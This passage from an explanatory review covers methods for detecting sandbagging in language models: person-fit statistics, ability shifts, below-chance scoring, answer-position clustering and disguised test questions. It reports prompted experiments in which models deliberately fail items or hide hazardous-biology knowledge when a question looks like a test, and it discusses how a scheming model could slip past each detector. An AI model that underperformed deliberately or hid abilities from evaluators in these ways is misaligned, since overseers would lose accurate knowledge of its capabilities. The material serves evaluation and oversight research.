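The correction assumes that the item response model is right and that the item parameters are known exactly. Sinharay also warns against using person fit as the only evidence of fraud and recommends combining it with sources such as seating charts, video and interviews.

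### Strange patterns in honest models

A model can also have a low l_z without deliberately underperforming. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice questions on 11 medical topics, without telling any model to underperform. They calculated a similar person-fit statistic for each model on each topic and found significant misfit at all levels of accuracy. Misfit was most common among weak models, especially those that had answered three or more very hard questions correctly.

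The researchers attribute this to brittle reactions to question format, but lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. A language model that guesses on 15 very hard questions with five options each will get three right on average. The item response model in this study had no guessing parameter, so it gave those successes a probability near zero. The scoring software also counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, which can make a language model fail easy questions. One variant of CodeLlama got 9.6% of the easy questions right and 13.7% of the medium ones.

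A model with uneven knowledge, such as one fine-tuned on law, can also produce low values. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often honest models produce low values on the same test before treating one as evidence of deliberate underperformance.

### An audit of 192 models

To set their cutoff, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look dangerous, and tell the truth. They then removed the items on which the models did not differ, leaving 5,067.

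Three traits explained 77% of the variation in the models' results: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and what the researchers call contextual harm. Models that were strict on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A model that becomes more cautious about everything could therefore look like an ordinary strict model on both benchmarks.

Person-fit statistics depend on accurate item parameters, which are hard to estimate from so few models. The researchers split the models in half and picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised this to 76%.

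The sandbagging experiment used 196 HarmBench items. A system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The prompt was framed as a plain instruction, a persona or an incentive. Its scope was uniform (every item), targeted (only the category of harm in which the model was weakest) or triggered (only when a certain phrase appeared).

The auditor had only the item parameters and one set of answers, with no honest run of the suspect model for comparison. A run counted as suspicious if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, as it was for 10% of 171 ordinary models. The textbook cutoff, the tenth percentile of a standard normal distribution, is −1.28 and would have flagged fewer than the intended 10% of ordinary models, as Sinharay's argument predicts.

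| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

With about 30 runs per scope, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 75% to 97% for the targeted rate and 21% to 53% for the uniform rate, but the difference between the rates is too large to be chance. With 100 items instead of 196, and the plain framing, the test still caught all 11 targeted runs, along with 1 of the 11 uniform ones.

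### Comparing a model with its own past

To detect uniform sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a second test, which re-estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares the result with an earlier estimate. The auditor flags any change larger than the smallest difference that 40 items can reliably detect at that level of ability.

The uniform instruction moved estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units on the log-odds scale, and by as much as 3.94. The targeted and triggered instructions moved it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The ability comparison caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that person-fit had missed. Together, the ability comparison and person-fit caught 94% to 97% of runs in each scope.

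Using both tests also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged 10% of honest models and their errors were independent, at least one test would flag 19% of honest models. Even a single test can produce mostly false alarms when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively, and person-fit flags 90% of them and 10% of the rest. It flags 45 sandbagging models and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

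A shift in ability can also come from an ordinary update, since providers sometimes change what runs behind a model's name. Even a short test may detect such a change, as a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the pairs among 134 models on at least one benchmark. An evaluator could easily mistake the change for sandbagging.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detect substitutions by comparing a model's answers item by item with stored answers from the model it is supposed to be. When they collected new answers from 16 services on 500 items each, this method identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. These comparisons depend on a stable scorer. Two runs of the same model typically disagreed on 2.8% of items with one benchmark's judge and on 25%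 with another's.

### Why person-fit catches selective suppression

On a Rasch test with 60 easy items (b = −2) and 40 hard ones (b = 2), an honest model with ability θ = 0 gets about 53 easy and 5 hard items right. If a model of the same ability deliberately fails ten easy chemistry items, its expected total falls from 58 to 49 and its estimated ability from 0 to about −0.77.

A model whose ability really is −0.77 would also average 49, but with a different mix:

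| | Easy items right | Hard items right | Average l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy items failed deliberately | 44 | 5 | about −1.7 |
| Ability lower by 0.77 on every item | 46 | 2 | about 0 |

The selective model still answers most of the test at full ability, so it does better on the hard items than expected from its new ability estimate. Uniform suppression shifts performance on all the items together, so the answers fit the lower estimate as well as they fitted the original one. Adding items would not help person-fit statistics detect uniform suppression. This is the identification problem again, and the earlier estimate solves it by supplying information from outside the current answers.

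In the experiment, "uniform" described where the instruction applied, so the log-odds did not necessarily change equally on every item. Some models may have become much more cautious about weapons than about insults. That could explain why person-fit flagged 7 of the 10 uniform runs with the incentive framing, though the detection rates alone can't confirm it.

### From refusals to capabilities

On HarmBench, a refusal counts as the right answer, so telling a model to be extra cautious raised its measured trait and made it look safer. This is more like job applicants giving flattering answers on a personality test than a model hiding what it knows about chemistry.

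l_z treats unexpected passes and unexpected failures alike, since passing an item with a 10% chance of success lowers it as much as failing one with a 90% chance. But the detection rates for the two may still differ on a capability test. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions add noise to honest answer patterns, which can hide deliberate errors. Deliberate errors on questions the model had an even chance of answering correctly add nothing to l_z, so it would work poorly on a test whose dangerous items are all of medium difficulty for the model.

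Refusing is also easier than giving a convincing wrong answer, which can require knowing the right one. The targeted instruction applied to each model's weakest category, where extra caution could change the most answers. It would have had no detectable effect in a category where the model already refused nearly everything.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that prompts induced all the sandbagging in their study, and that a scheming model could vary its answers in ways that are harder to catch. Their results are good evidence that person-fit detects selective changes in behaviour, but evaluators should not use the 90% and 97% figures as detection rates for hidden capabilities. To estimate those rates, an evaluator would need to repeat the experiment on a test with right and wrong answers, using models with known hidden abilities, such as password-locked ones.

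### Scoring worse than chance

Psychologists test for feigned memory loss by asking questions with two possible answers, such as which of two pictures the person saw earlier. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right. On 50 questions, guessing gives 16 or fewer right answers less than 1% of the time, so a person who scores that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

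A score below chance is strong evidence of faking, but most people who fake never score that low. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, the source of the economics results described at the start, Cacioli tested whether language models would score below chance when instructed to underperform. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and a score had to be about 6% or lower to count as clearly below chance. Before collecting data, Cacioli specified that the idea would be worth pursuing only if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored that low.

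None of them did. The lowest score under the instruction to underperform was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B in law. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject.

When Cacioli gave the models a more specific instruction, to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen got only 2.4% of the economics questions right and Phi got 3.0%, while Llama stayed above 10%. Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid right answers, but telling them to underperform did not make them do so.

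A score below chance is also weaker evidence of deliberate underperformance for language models than for people. Several small models mentioned earlier scored below chance because the software could not read their replies. An evaluator should therefore apply the test only to replies that contain a clear choice. Even then, the score shows that the model avoided correct answers but not whether it did so on its own initiative, because someone may have prompted it to give unlikely answers.

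### Clustering on answer positions

Llama-3-8B followed the instruction to underperform, but mostly by favouring certain answer letters. It chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%, whereas choosing the ten letters equally often would give 10% each. When Cacioli told it to do badly, its accuracy on physics questions rose by 32.7 percentage points where the right answer was E and fell by 22.7 points where it was A.

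Cacioli measured the clustering with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 10

pₖ is the share of answers that went to letter k. H is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally, 0 if it always gives the same letter, and 0.30 if it splits its answers evenly between two. Llama's H fell from 0.977 under the plain prompt to 0.793.

The questions might have caused this, for instance if their most tempting wrong answers were often in the middle of the list. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, also by Cacioli, tested this by moving each question's options down the list by one to nine places, wrapping from the end to the start. A model that selects by content should follow its chosen option to the new letter, while one that selects by position should keep the same letter.

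The overall distribution of letters barely changed. Llama chose E for 51.2% of its answers before the rotation and 49.9% after it. Half the sum of the absolute changes in the letters' shares was 0.025 for the rotation, compared with 0.481 for the switch from the plain prompt to the instruction to underperform. Rotating the options under the plain prompt changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.7 points, so the clustering came from the instruction.

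Individual answers were much less stable. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3% of the questions, followed the content on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. Cacioli had decided in advance that Llama would have to keep the same letter on more than 50% of the questions to confirm selection by position, so the planned test was inconclusive. A repeat with random sampling was also inconclusive, as Llama kept the same letter on only 18.1%.

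Llama's answers also still depended on the content of the questions. After the rotation, it got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E. Choosing E half the time regardless of content would have given about 50%. Its preference for E seems to have combined with some remaining knowledge of the answers.

Only one model showed the effect clearly. Phi favoured J in the first experiment but not in the second. Cacioli also notes that other high-pressure prompts might cause clustering without sandbagging, which would produce false alarms at an unknown rate.

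### Six instructions to fail

In a third experiment, Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, tested how the wording of the instruction matters by giving Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B the same 2,000 questions with six different instructions. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The last column is the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model answered it correctly. A negative value means the model still did better on easier questions.

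| Instruction | Accuracy | Entropy of letters | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 38.4% | 0.97 | – |
| Vague hostile instruction | 29.9% | 0.92 | −0.57 |
| Underperform deliberately | 21.7% | 0.70 | −0.37 |
| Imitate limited ability | 14.2% | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| Invert the answer directly | 13.5% | 0.86 | −0.12 |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.01 | +0.07 |
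| Choose the least likely option | 16.9% | 0.80 | −0.17 |

When told to find the right answer and then avoid it, Llama-3-8B chose option I for 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for 87.4%. Their accuracy was near 10% because I is the right answer to about one question in ten. An evaluator who saw only the score would mistake this for ignorance, but one who also saw the chosen letters would notice the problem immediately. Both models also always chose I when Cacioli gave them a prompt about the answer format with no question in it.

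Entropy alone would miss other cases. Cacioli's rule flags a set of answers if entropy is below 0.90 and one letter makes up more than 40% of them. For Llama-3-8B, the rule catches three of the six instructions. It misses the direct inversion, although accuracy fell from 38.4% to 13.5%.

A model can also cluster its answers without ignoring the questions. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B gave about half its answers to one letter but was still more accurate on easier questions. This measure of difficulty is crude, however, because each model answered each question only once under the plain prompt, and a question counts as difficult if the same model got it wrong that time. Asking each question several times, or estimating difficulty from many other models, would give a better measure and would also let an analyst calculate l_z for the same data.

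### Asking the question in a way that doesn't look like a test

If a model underperforms only when it recognises a test, an evaluator can disguise some of the questions and compare the results. One experiment tested three models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by turning multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology into two open-ended versions. One version read like a formal evaluation, and the other had the loose spelling and phrasing of an ordinary chat. Each run used 200 questions.

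A system prompt told the models to answer wrongly if a question looked like a laboratory's pre-release test, and correctly if it looked like a real user's question. With this prompt, all three models were at least 50% less accurate on formally worded versions of the questions than on casually worded ones. Without the prompt, accuracy on the two versions differed negligibly, so the formal wording had not made the questions harder. Adding a sentence that announced an evaluation also lowered accuracy on the casual versions by at least 50%, which suggests that the models had mostly taken these versions for real users' questions. GPT-5.2 was as accurate on the casual versions with the system prompt as without it.

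The result shows that models can follow such a rule and that casual wording can avoid triggering it. But the prompt told the models to react to the same difference that the experiment measured. A model that developed its own reasons to hide an ability might use other clues, such as the subject of the question. If it treated every question about dangerous biology as a possible test, it would answer both versions badly and the experiment would show no gap.

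The accuracy figures exclude refusals, so a model that refused more of the formal questions would be scored on different questions in each version. The rewritten questions were also only spot-checked. An evaluator could reduce both problems by comparing only questions the model answered in both versions and checking that each pair has the same correct answer.

*Same Question, Different Lies* extends the idea to several versions of each question. Its method, Cross-Context Consistency, assumes that a model that lacks an ability will make consistent mistakes, while one that is pretending will contradict itself because it must choose how to fail each time. The method needs neither access to the model's internal activity nor examples of sandbagging. According to the summary published by MATS, an independent research programme, it retained some ability to identify sandbagging where other answer-based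 methods failed, in tests that included both prompted and fine-tuned models.

Treating inconsistent answers as a sign of deliberate underperformance is questionable, because honest models are inconsistent too, even when only the white space in a prompt changes. A deliberately underperforming model could also be perfectly consistent if it followed a simple rule, such as failing every question about toxins. The method should therefore work best when an evaluator has measured how often honest models of similar ability contradict themselves on the same rewordings.

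### What each test needs in advance

| Test | Needed in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | Item parameters and typical l_z values from many other models | Uniform suppression, imitation of a weaker model, errors on items of medium difficulty |
| Ability shift | An earlier, honest estimate on the same scale | Suppression already present in the earlier estimate, small selective drops |
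| Below-chance score | A known guessing rate and readable choices | Any underperformance that stops at or above chance |
| Answer positions | The letters the model uses under ordinary prompts | Wrong answers spread evenly over the letters, and all free-text tests |
| Formal and casual versions | Two equally difficult versions of each question | A model that treats both versions the same way |
| Consistency across rewordings | Several versions and the normal rate of inconsistency | Underperformance that follows a stable rule |

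Sandbagging can distort the item parameters. If many of the models used for calibration deliberately failed the same questions about weapons, the estimated difficulty of those questions would be too high. A new model that failed them would then have an ordinary l_z. Calibrating on models that evaluators have fine-tuned to perform their best would reduce this risk but cost much more.

An earlier ability estimate matters most before a new model is released, which is also when it is hardest to get. A developer can use an estimate from the model's predecessor, but the new model should normally be better. If it hides all of its improvement, the comparison shows no change. Developers could instead track ability through training and look for a topic on which the model stops improving while it keeps improving on related ones. That would give them a reason to try elicitation on that topic first.
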